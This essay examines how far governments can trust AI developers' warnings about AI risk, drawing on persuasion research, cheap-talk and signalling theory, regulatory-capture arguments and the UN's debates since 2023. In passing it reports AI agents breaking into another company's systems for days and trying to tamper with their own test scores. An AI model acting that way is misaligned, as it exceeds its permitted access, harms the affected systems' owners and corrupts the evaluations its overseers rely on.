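Testimony against interest is a statement that seems to harm the person making it, and people often believe it more readily for that reason. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. They had students read an interview with a convicted criminal, who argued for either stronger or weaker courts. Other students read the same arguments from a respected official. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him. When he argued for stronger ones, he was about as persuasive as the official. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a psychology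 textbook, uses the experiment to explain why people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at why this works in a 1978 experiment. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes it. Subjects read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The researchers varied what subjects knew about him. Some learned about his past work, which was with either industry or environmentalists, and some learned about his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and people who lived off tourism.

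The speech was more persuasive when subjects did not expect it, given the lawyer's past or his audience. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, subjects thought he was insincere. When he had an environmentalist past, they thought he was sincere but doubted that he saw the facts accurately. The researchers called the first problem a reporting bias, because the speaker may not say what he believes, and the second a knowledge bias, because what he believes may be wrong.

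AI developers can have either bias. A company that profits from alarm has a reporting bias. A researcher who joined an AI company because he already thought AI would transform the world, and who works among people who agree, has a knowledge bias. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety, so a warning from Anthropic is unsurprising. A warning that costs its author money is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong. Outside evidence is a better check on whether a warning is correct, so METR's investigation is valuable even to someone who never doubted Amodei's honesty.

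These experiments measured how persuasive such speakers were, not how often they were right. They suggest that Guterres chose an effective argument, but they do not show that governments would be wise to accept it. Wood also notes that some studies did not find the effect, and she suspected that it would weaken when listeners strongly disagreed with the message. Those listeners might look for a hidden motive instead of crediting the facts. A government that already thinks AI risk is exaggerated may react this way.

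Experiments have found that reluctant witnesses persuade people better than biased witnesses do, but no better than neutral ones. By that measure, governments would lose little by relying mainly on the Scientific Panel's warning rather than the developers'.

### When talk is cheap

Posting a warning on X takes almost no money or effort. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it is free and nobody can check it. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) explain that an expert whose interests differ from those of the person she advises has a reason to use her knowledge strategically, and that person has a reason to allow for her bias.

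In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that if the sender's and receiver's interests differ, the sender will never reveal exactly what she knows. At best she will reveal it approximately, and her message can be more precise when their interests are closer.

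Suppose, for example, that the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that a company knows the number. The government wants the strength of its rules to match the danger, but the company wants them 0.1 stronger, perhaps to hold back its rivals. If the government believed exact figures from the company, the company would add 0.1 to each. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

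A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the company says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", the government sets its rules at 0.15, the middle of that range. On hearing "high", it sets them at 0.65. A company that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants rules at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two messages. Below 0.3 it prefers to say "low", and above 0.3 it prefers to say "high", so it gains nothing by lying. It cannot credibly convey anything more precise. If the company wanted rules 0.25 or more above the government's choice, nothing it said would be informative.

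If the company instead wants rules 0.1 weaker than the government does, the dividing line moves from 0.3 to 0.7, and on hearing "high" the government sets its rules at 0.85 instead of 0.65. The same word therefore justifies a stronger response when it comes from a company that wants weaker rules. Premise 3 relies on this effect, which applies to developers only if they also want weaker rules than the government does.

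Raising alarm can hurt a developer by frightening customers, inviting lawsuits and leading to laws that delay profitable products. It can also bring the developer prestige, contracts for safety work, and rules that hurt competitors more than the company itself. A government should therefore ask whom each request would hurt. Anthropic's request for compulsory evaluators inside its own offices would burden Anthropic itself. Its alarm should carry less weight as support for its request that Washington stop advanced chip sales to China, because that would burden its rivals.

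### How far a warning should move an estimate

Governments can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to estimate roughly how much weight to give a warning. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger, and that companies would warn of such a danger 90% of the time if it were real. How much a warning should change the government's estimate then depends on how often companies would warn if there were no danger.

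Suppose the danger has a 10% chance of being real, and companies would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 imagined worlds, the danger is real in 100, and companies warn in 90 of these. They also warn in 270 of the 900 safe worlds. A government that hears a warning is therefore in one of 360 worlds, and the danger is real in 90 of them, or 25%. If companies would warn in 80% of the safe worlds, there would be 720 false warnings, and the danger would be real in only 90 of the 810 worlds with a warning, or about 11%.

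| Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Estimate before the warning | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% | About 11% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

If companies would warn just as often without any danger, their warnings are not evidence for or against it. A sceptic who shows that developers have selfish reasons for sounding the alarm only returns the government's estimate to its original 10%, and still needs a separate reason to think that AI is safe.

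Warnings from three companies are stronger evidence than a warning from one, but much weaker than three independent warnings would be. If the three were independent, and each company gave false warnings 30% of the time, the estimate would rise from 10% to 75%. But Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it came out, and the executives read the same research and hire from one another. The same caution applies to Guterres's reference to "a growing number" of developers.

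### What a costly signal adds

A statement is more credible when the speaker backs it with a costly signal, a sacrifice that someone insincere would be unlikely to make. Costly signals address a problem that *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, places at the centre of many conflicts: people cannot convey what they privately know just by saying it if everyone can see that they have a reason to lie.

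CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI and described four kinds of costly signal. A company can tie its hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to let outsiders test its models. It can sink costs by building expensive test facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as years of checks on how a data centre uses its chips. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it pays at once but may recover. An example is research that makes a model's workings easier to understand, which may also improve the product. Such research is weak evidence of alarm, because a company that feared nothing might pay for it anyway.

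An expensive signal should change a government's estimate much more. Suppose companies would hold back a profitable model half the time if the danger were real, but only 5% of the time if it were not. A government that put the chance of real danger at 10% should raise it to about 53% after seeing companies hold back such a model. These figures are also invented, and Anthropic's short training delay probably justifies a much smaller rise, because it cost the company little.

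Developers' warnings would also be more credible if someone could check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can keep quiet but cannot lie, because others can verify what they say. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would move AI companies closer to the second case. If an evaluator with access to the records published her own account of an incident, a government would no longer have to guess how Amodei's motives had affected his. Her account would also help correct honest mistakes, which a costly signal does not.

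### Warnings as advertising

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2023 that frightening talk about AI was good for the companies selling it. A product that could end the world must be very powerful, and businesses that hear this will worry about being left without it. Investors may also conclude that the product is powerful. On this view, developers' alarm is evidence of a sales strategy, and Guterres helped promote their products when he repeated it to the General Assembly.

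The objection fits some warnings better than others. Vague talk of a godlike machine flatters the company that is about to build it. But a company makes its product less attractive when it admits that its agents broke into another company's systems and tried to tamper with their own test scores, because businesses want software that does what they ask. The incident reports of 2026 are therefore stronger evidence than the executives' forecasts, and Guterres had access to them when he spoke. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, answered the same objection at the Security Council the next day.

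The reply is incomplete. Customers may be impressed that an AI agent can break into anything at all, and may hope that the fault can be fixed. Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, so it benefits when the public worries about careless ones. Governments should therefore expect more false warnings, but they have no reason to assume that every warning is false.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

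On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to Clark's essay about the mysterious creature by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Vice President JD Vance had made a similar attack on established AI companies at the Paris summit that February.

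The charge draws on an older theory. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle observed that businesses often want the protection that regulation can give them. His examples include airline executives who missed regulated fares and thirteenth-century London weavers who benefited from a Magna Carta clause on the cloth that others could make. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he said that industry and labour want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses", and that a well-drafted rule can provide it while the public thinks the rule exists for the public's benefit.

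The title comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. In *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, Lee writes that Baptists supported these laws because they thought it was wrong to drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers supported them because a ban on legal sales left more customers for their moonshine. The bootleggers' interest alone might not have won over the legislature, but the Baptists gave the ban a respectable reason.

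In AI, the worried researchers would be the Baptists and the large companies the bootleggers. A hypothetical $50 million licence would hardly affect OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. Amodei might be both, believing in the danger while running a company that would gain from the rules. If so, a law he sincerely supported could still be bad for the public.

Anthropic's replies in 2025 varied in quality. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. This does not answer a charge about motives, though it may have calmed the White House. Nolan (2025) reported a week later, in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, that Amodei had rejected the accusation and stressed his agreement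 with Vance. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company.

A better answer is that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that Anthropic endorsed, puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A company that wanted to crush start-ups would have backed a law that put those duties on smaller developers too. This answer does not cover some of Anthropic's other requests, such as chip controls or the power to block unsafe models.

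Sacks had interests too, since he is a venture capitalist and people who invest in start-ups have reason to dislike rules that slow their companies down. If a motive were enough to dismiss Anthropic's warning, his objection could be dismissed on the same grounds.

Capture can also take the form of weak rules or none at all. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that companies would use their influence to prevent regulation, weaken it, or make it favour some goals over others. The method they described most often was agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews. A company that keeps lawmakers talking about its preferred danger is setting the agenda, so the finding gives some support to Sacks. But the interviews also suggest that a government that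 ignores the warnings for fear of capture may do what much of the industry wants.

Even a selfish company can be right about a danger. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them. Critics noted that it stood to profit from selling substitutes. Governments, which had atmospheric measurements as well as DuPont's word, agreed on limits the next year in the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is now recovering. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle himself called his theory "crude". A government cannot use it to judge whether the Baptists, who support a rule on moral grounds, are right. But the theory is a reason to find out who would pay for each rule, and to get evidence from someone who would not profit.

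### Harms that are already here

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and colleagues raised another objection in March 2023, in reply to an open letter that asked for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of imagined future minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. A company can benefit from attention to a distant catastrophe if it keeps people from asking how the company treats the workers who label its data.

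In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, and they remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee that spends time on runaway AI has less time for discrimination and privacy.

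Guterres had an answer to this objection in the address, where he complained about concentrated power and asked for protection for children as well as warning about AI agents going rogue. Some measures would also serve both purposes. A duty to report serious incidents would cover a chatbot that harms a teenager as well as an agent that escapes its controls. The objection is stronger against expensive measures that help only with future dangers, such as an international system to watch data centres, because they compete more directly for money and officials.

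### Disagreement among developers

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was nonsense, arguing that language models lacked lasting memory, could not plan and did not understand the physical world. If experts of this standing disagree, a government may reasonably wonder why it should listen to the worried ones.

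LeCun's reasons are now partly out of date. Agents that can keep up a break-in for five days can evidently plan well enough to do harm, whatever they understand about the physical world. But the objection does not depend on him. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, so roughly half or more thought it less likely than that.

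The experts really do disagree, so it would be wrong to tell governments that they all expect a catastrophe. But their disagreement is a weak reason to do nothing. If half the engineers who inspected a bridge thought it had at least a one-in-ten chance of collapse, few mayors would keep it open until the other half agreed. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for worry, because bridge engineers have seen many bridges fall and AI researchers have never seen an AI catastrophe. Even so, a government does not need experts to agree before it pays for inspections.

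### Why the companies do not simply stop

In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop. His demand raises a problem for premise 4, that companies cannot manage the danger alone, because nobody forces Amodei to train another model. A factory owner who believed his product might kill millions would close the factory, and people would doubt his sincerity if he asked for regulation while opening a bigger one.

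The companies answer that a rival would take their place. The table below gives invented scores for how good each outcome would be for one company, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company keeps racing | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company scores higher by racing. If both race, each scores 2, but each would score 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company in this position can sincerely fear the race and still take part, and it would have good reason to ask a government to slow everyone down.

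This result depends heavily on the scores. If an executive thought that racing was likely to kill everyone, every score in the bottom row would be terrible, and stopping would be the better choice even if his rival continued, unless he was sure that the rival would cause the same disaster without him. Executives who continue must therefore think either that the danger is moderate or that their own company makes the race safer. Anthropic has long held the second view, which is convenient for it and hard for anyone else to check.

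OpenAI's slower work on Astra and Anthropic's delay in training also show that companies can do something alone. "We cannot manage this alone" is true of the race as a whole, but it is a poor excuse for failing to reduce a particular risk when a company could do so without giving up much.

A company's support for binding rules that would apply to itself is a fairer test of its sincerity. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Musk supported the bill, though it would also have covered his company. Governments have little reason to believe an executive who calls for regulation but opposes every specific bill.

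Premise 4 also combines two problems. Companies cannot slow down safely if their rivals do not, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably do what people want. A law that applies to everyone can solve the first problem, but it can only give researchers more time and money to work on the second.

### From a danger to a duty

Premise 5 is easy to accept, but how much protection governments owe their citizens depends on what that protection costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost 100 and a safeguard would prevent it entirely. A safeguard that costs 5 is worth buying at any probability above 5%, so a government that starts at 10% should buy it even without a warning from any company. A safeguard that costs 20 is worth buying at 25% but not at 11%.

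Developers' credibility therefore matters most for drastic measures. A government can require companies to report incidents, let evaluators in and protect employees who speak out without deciding whether Amodei is an honest witness. It needs much better evidence before it orders a long pause, which would also delay medicines and other benefits that its citizens want. Critics who think the warnings are self-serving have a good reason to resist drastic measures, but a weak reason to resist the modest ones.

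The argument's last step, from a danger that crosses borders to a duty to act together (premise 6), is too quick. Even if no government can fully protect its citizens alone, the American government could greatly reduce the danger by regulating the companies on its own territory, and it does not need a treaty to start. A shared danger is a reason to cooperate, but waiting for everyone to agree could become an excuse for delay.

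"Together" could also mean fewer than all 193 members of the UN. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the problem. Two governments can agree faster than 193, and they could keep technical details secret, which matters when those details explain how to break into computers. Someone who accepts all six premises could reasonably conclude that the General Assembly was the wrong audience.

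The case for the UN has to rest on other arguments, about fairness and trust. People in Kenya or Peru would suffer from a worldwide failure of computer networks as much as Americans would, but they would have no say in a deal between two rivals who might settle for rules that protect their own companies. The UN's Scientific Panel answers to all UN members and gives smaller countries a source of evidence other than the companies and their host governments. These arguments support a UN role in assessing the danger more strongly than in controlling it, because the UN could not enforce limits on either of the two countries that matter most.

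Developers' warnings also don't settle which measures a government should take, even if it believes every warning. Amodei wants a speed limit, while the employees who signed the July statement asked only for the ability to slow down. Developers may know how an AI model works, but that does not make them experts on laws or treaties.

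## Guterres's first use of the argument in 2023

Guterres cited developers' alarm about AI more than three years before his last address to the general debate. On 12 June 2023, at a press briefing in New York about lies and hate speech online, he said that alarm bells over generative AI were deafening and that "they are loudest from the developers who designed it". Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request, had become famous over the previous six months through ChatGPT. He added that these scientists and experts had called AI a threat to humanity's existence "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", and said, "We must take those warnings seriously."

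The United Nations' official transcript of the briefing, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, confirms the wording. Guterres's official prepared statement, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), has the same words but splits the line about developers into two sentences.

Guterres spent three sentences on the warnings. He then offered three UN projects as the answer: a Global Digital Compact, a New Agenda for Peace and an accord on the global governance of AI. He had proposed the first two in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the developers had given him a new argument for plans he already had. He then returned to his main subject, saying generative AI "must not distract us" from the damage digital technology was already doing. Critics of the warnings had made much the same complaint that spring.

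When reporters pressed Guterres on the AI companies, he told them that OpenAI's chief executive had recently joined a meeting of his senior managers, and that people on the front line of AI development were "the first to say that regulation is needed". But he added, "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean". In September 2026 he again described developers as being on the front line, but did not repeat this doubt. By then some developers had explained what they meant. Amodei, for example, had asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory.

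Guterres did not think governments could simply write rules for AI companies to obey. He said AI changed too quickly and states had invested too little in their own administrations to match the companies' technical knowledge. He wanted binding law for a few matters, such as autonomous weapons. For much of the rest, he wanted codes of conduct that governments and companies could keep revising.

### The two open statements

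On 12 June, Guterres compared AI with nuclear war. He named no document, but the comparison suggests he was referring to a one-sentence statement that AI executives and scientists had signed two weeks earlier. Reporters at the briefing brought up that statement and an older letter calling for a pause.

The Future of Life Institute published the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days before. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the important developers, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories complained of a race to build digital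 minds that "not even their creators" could understand, predict or reliably control.

Few people on the letter's list of prominent signatories worked for AI companies. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which makes image generators; Connor Leahy ran a start-up called Conjecture; and three others were researchers at DeepMind. Musk signed as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are not on the list, but the letter cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now." The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 31,810.

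The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three laboratories, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, did sign this one. Other signatories included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer; Bengio; and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI research. Meta's leaders did not sign.

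The heads of the laboratories signed the May statement, which committed them to nothing, but not the March letter, which would have stopped their most valuable work for half a year. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they were ready to give anything up. The center that organised the statement had kept it short so that people who disagreed about other risks and about remedies could still voice concern about the most severe risks. Guterres could cite the people who ran the leading laboratories, but the statement contained no measure for him to recommend to governments.

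Guterres also made the statement slightly stronger than it was. Giving extinction from AI priority alongside nuclear war doesn't imply that the two dangers are equally large. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had blurred this difference itself in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Many of the signatories had never designed an AI system, including philosophers, climate scientists, legal scholars and a former president of Estonia.

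Both texts were mainly about systems that did not exist yet. In 2023, developers had no incident like the break-in at Hugging Face to cite, so a government that wanted evidence had to rely largely on the developers' judgement of where the technology was going.

### An atomic agency for AI

At the June briefing, Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked Guterres whether the UN should use its power to bring countries together, given that AI's own makers had signed such a statement. He said he would not compete with a member state that was already planning a summit. Britain held that summit at Bletchley Park in November. Guterres promised to create a high-level advisory body on AI after the UN's September meetings, and said he would favour a new AI agency "inspired by" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) if member states wanted one.

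The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and sends inspectors to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Guterres liked it as a model because it had deep technical knowledge and some power to regulate, "even if limited". He stressed that only member states, not his own staff, could create such a body for AI.

OpenAI had suggested the same model three weeks earlier. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than people at most things. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests, and the authority could restrict use of the system. Inspectors might find such projects by tracking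 computing power and energy use, which are hard to hide at that scale.

Guterres's support for an AI watchdog shows the developers' influence more clearly than any other step he took in 2023. News24Wire's *UN chief Guterres backs proposal to form watchdog to monitor AI* (2023) reported that the idea came from AI executives, though Guterres said only that people in several sectors had discussed it. But OpenAI had published its version in May, and he had just met its chief executive, so the company very likely influenced the remedy he favoured as well as his description of the danger.

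OpenAI's version had a limit that Guterres did not repeat. The founders wrote that existing systems carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and they wanted companies to be free to build less capable models without licences or audits. The strict rules would therefore have applied to future systems and apparently not to ChatGPT, which OpenAI was already selling. Critics could cite this as evidence that the company was steering regulators away from its current business. A defender could answer that an agency with inspectors should focus on the most dangerous projects.

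Guterres was less receptive to the March letter's request. When a reporter asked whether he supported a pause, he called it "an interesting idea" but doubted that it would solve the problem, because after some pauses "everything goes on the same". His objection then was about how people would use the time, whereas in September 2026 he worried about who would take part in a pause and whether anyone could verify it. Amodei's case for pacing depends on an answer to the 2023 objection. He thinks researchers can now learn enough from misbehaving models to make an extra year or two worthwhile.

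### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

Five weeks after the briefing, on 18 July, Guterres took the argument to the Security Council. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the meeting as one of the signature events of Britain's turn in the Council's rotating monthly presidency. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired it. The invited speakers were Guterres, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed both of that spring's statements.

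Guterres referred to AI's developers twice, according to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). He first said that "even its own designers have no idea" where generative AI might lead. Later he said that its creators had warned of much bigger, potentially catastrophic and existential risks ahead, and added that without action "we are derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations". He was now telling the most powerful governments in the UN that they would be failing in a duty if they did nothing, whereas in June he had only asked people to take the warnings seriously.

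His two claims about the developers are consistent only if their warning is about a possibility. Designers who have no idea where their powerful technology will lead cannot know that it will lead to catastrophe, though they cannot rule it out either. This is a reasonable ground for caution, but it gives governments no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

Clark described the designers' ignorance more carefully, telling the Council that building AI was like building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". Developers could make the systems work, but after release people found uses for them that the developers had not foreseen, and some of those uses could be harmful. A system that helps scientists understand biology might also help someone make a biological weapon. A system could also have subtle faults that its developers had missed.

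Clark's main message was that governments could not leave the development of AI "solely to private-sector actors". He wanted them to learn to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and faults, because without tests they could not hold companies to account and the companies would continue to know more than they did. He said governments that failed to invest in testing risked regulatory capture. He did not mention extinction or ask for a pause. Two years later, David Sacks accused Clark's company of pursuing regulatory capture.

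Clark also warned that any approach would fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" without the measurements to support them. He named no example, but the warning raises a problem for the agency that Guterres had just recommended. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. By Clark's account, there were no standards or even best practices in 2023 for testing the most advanced AI systems, so an AI inspector would not have known what to measure.

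It was Zeng, the academic, who told the Council that AI could cause human extinction. He argued that existing systems were information-processing tools with no real understanding, so people should never trust them to make decisions. He thought even these tools carried some risk of extinction, because they might exploit human weaknesses and nobody had found a way to prevent that. He also argued that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and thought a solution might take decades. He proposed that the Council set up a working group on AI, but none of its members took up the proposal in their speeches.

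Guterres had softened his proposal since June. He now welcomed calls for a new UN entity modeled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The aviation organization sets standards that national regulators apply, and the climate panel assesses research but does not carry out inspections. By naming all three, he left states free to choose a much weaker body than the one OpenAI had described.

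### How the Council's members answered

None of the 15 members endorsed the new entity in its speech, and none mentioned either open statement. Two repeated what Guterres had said about the makers of AI. Albania's representative said that even the engineers who design AI models often do not fully understand how the models arrive at their outputs, though he called people who feared for civilisation "more alarmist". Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that some models had abilities beyond "the understanding and control of their creators", and compared the situation to the Sorcerer's Apprentice.

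Mozambique also said that states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if "credible evidence" emerged that it threatened human existence. The country's minister had accepted that the makers did not fully understand their systems, but evidently did not think that this, or a signed statement from chief executives, was enough to justify a treaty.

Like Guterres, Russia's representative argued from how little was known about AI, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He said that the unknowns were still far more numerous than the knowns, so experts should first work out what the risks were, a discussion "likely to take years", and that the Security Council was the wrong place for it. He opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI", a position that would rule out an agency with inspectors. He also said that the main threat came from unscrupulous Western users of AI, not from the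 technology.

Uncertainty can be a reason to act or to wait, depending on what happens if people wait and turn out to be wrong. A country usually has time to study a danger that grows slowly and whose damage can be repaired. If developers might build a system that nobody can stop, the study could end too late. To answer Russia, Guterres needed to show that waiting could be this dangerous, and quoting the designers on their own ignorance did not show that.

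China was friendlier to the UN. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the organisation and wanted to prevent AI from "running away from us like a wild horse", in the official translation. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) and other news reports gave the phrase as "runaway horse". Zhang said that people must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments", but he didn't propose a way to do it. Employees of American AI companies asked for something similar in July 2026. Zhang also wanted each country to govern AI according to its own conditions, and he criticised developed countries that obstructed others' technology, most likely meaning American limits on chip sales to China.

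The United States representative described steps that Washington was already taking, including a meeting between President Biden and AI companies in May, voluntary guidelines for managing AI's risks, and a proposed declaration on military use. He said that no country should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He did not mention a new agency or the developers' warnings. Because most of the leading developers were American, the United States was the government best placed to act on those warnings, and it offered the Council principles and voluntary measures.

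Brazil objected to holding the discussion in the Security Council. Its ambassador read out a paragraph written by ChatGPT, then argued that most effects of AI would come from peaceful uses and that the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was the better forum for a long discussion. Ghana agreed that the Council should not be the only body to discuss AI. The United Arab Emirates wanted rules soon but warned against regulating so heavily that emerging countries could not innovate. Ecuador asked for a legally binding international framework.

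The meeting ended after a little over two hours without a decision. An AI executive had appeared before the Council for the first time, but nothing in the speeches suggests that developers' alarm had changed any government's position. Council meetings on AI from 2024 on began with much the same disagreements.

### The advisory body and the agency

Guterres formed his High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* (2024). The idea dated from a plan for digital cooperation that he had published in 2020, so it cannot have originated in developers' alarm, but that alarm probably hastened the body's creation and shaped its task. He announced the body in June 2023 while answering a question about the developers' warning, and its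 terms of reference included an invitation to recommend the functions, form and timing of "a new international agency" for AI.

Several members of the advisory body had signed public warnings about AI. James Manyika of Google, one of the two chairs, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had signed the extinction statement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, had signed the pause letter, and Zeng had signed both. These signatories were a small part of the membership, and the final report represented a majority view that no member had to accept in full.

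The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published that report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. It made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build skills, a fund for countries that lack computing power and data, a framework for AI training data, and a small AI office within the UN's administration.

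The members did not recommend an agency. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". They also considered the IAEA an imperfect model. Nuclear weapons need particular materials, which are unevenly spread and mostly controlled by governments, and a weapons programme is expensive and hard to hide. The members expected neither to be true of AI weapons, and private companies hold much of the most powerful AI. OpenAI's founders had partly anticipated this objection when they suggested tracking computing power and energy. Such tracking might work for the largest training projects, but it would not help against someone running a smaller model on ordinary machines.

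The members wrote that an agency might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated. Possible triggers included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. They recognised that, given AI's speed, a response that waited for a trigger might "come too late", so they wanted the scientific panel to keep watch. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology and one of the members, told reporters that the UN did not need an agency for now, but that the report was "not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

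After the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026, developers described something close to the first of these triggers. Yet news reports of Guterres's last address mention a risk management framework with independent oversight and do not mention a new agency. He may have concluded that states that refused an agency in 2024 would refuse again.

Developers' warnings had a small but visible influence on the 2024 report. The members had met people who feared a dark future, "and even extinction", and a footnote to those words links to the statement that Altman and Amodei signed. In the next paragraph the members wrote that they did not know whether the hopeful or the dark future was more likely, and that they would concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks. Elsewhere they found it "telling" that leading scientists had been among the strongest advocates of limiting both nuclear technology and AI.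 They took the warnings as a reason to keep studying the danger, which is much less than Guterres had asked of the Security Council.

### The General Assembly's resolution and the Global Digital Compact

Member states adopted two agreements on AI in the same period. In March 2024 the General Assembly passed resolution 78/265, its first on AI in general, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The non-binding resolution encouraged states to make civilian AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" and to share its benefits with developing countries.

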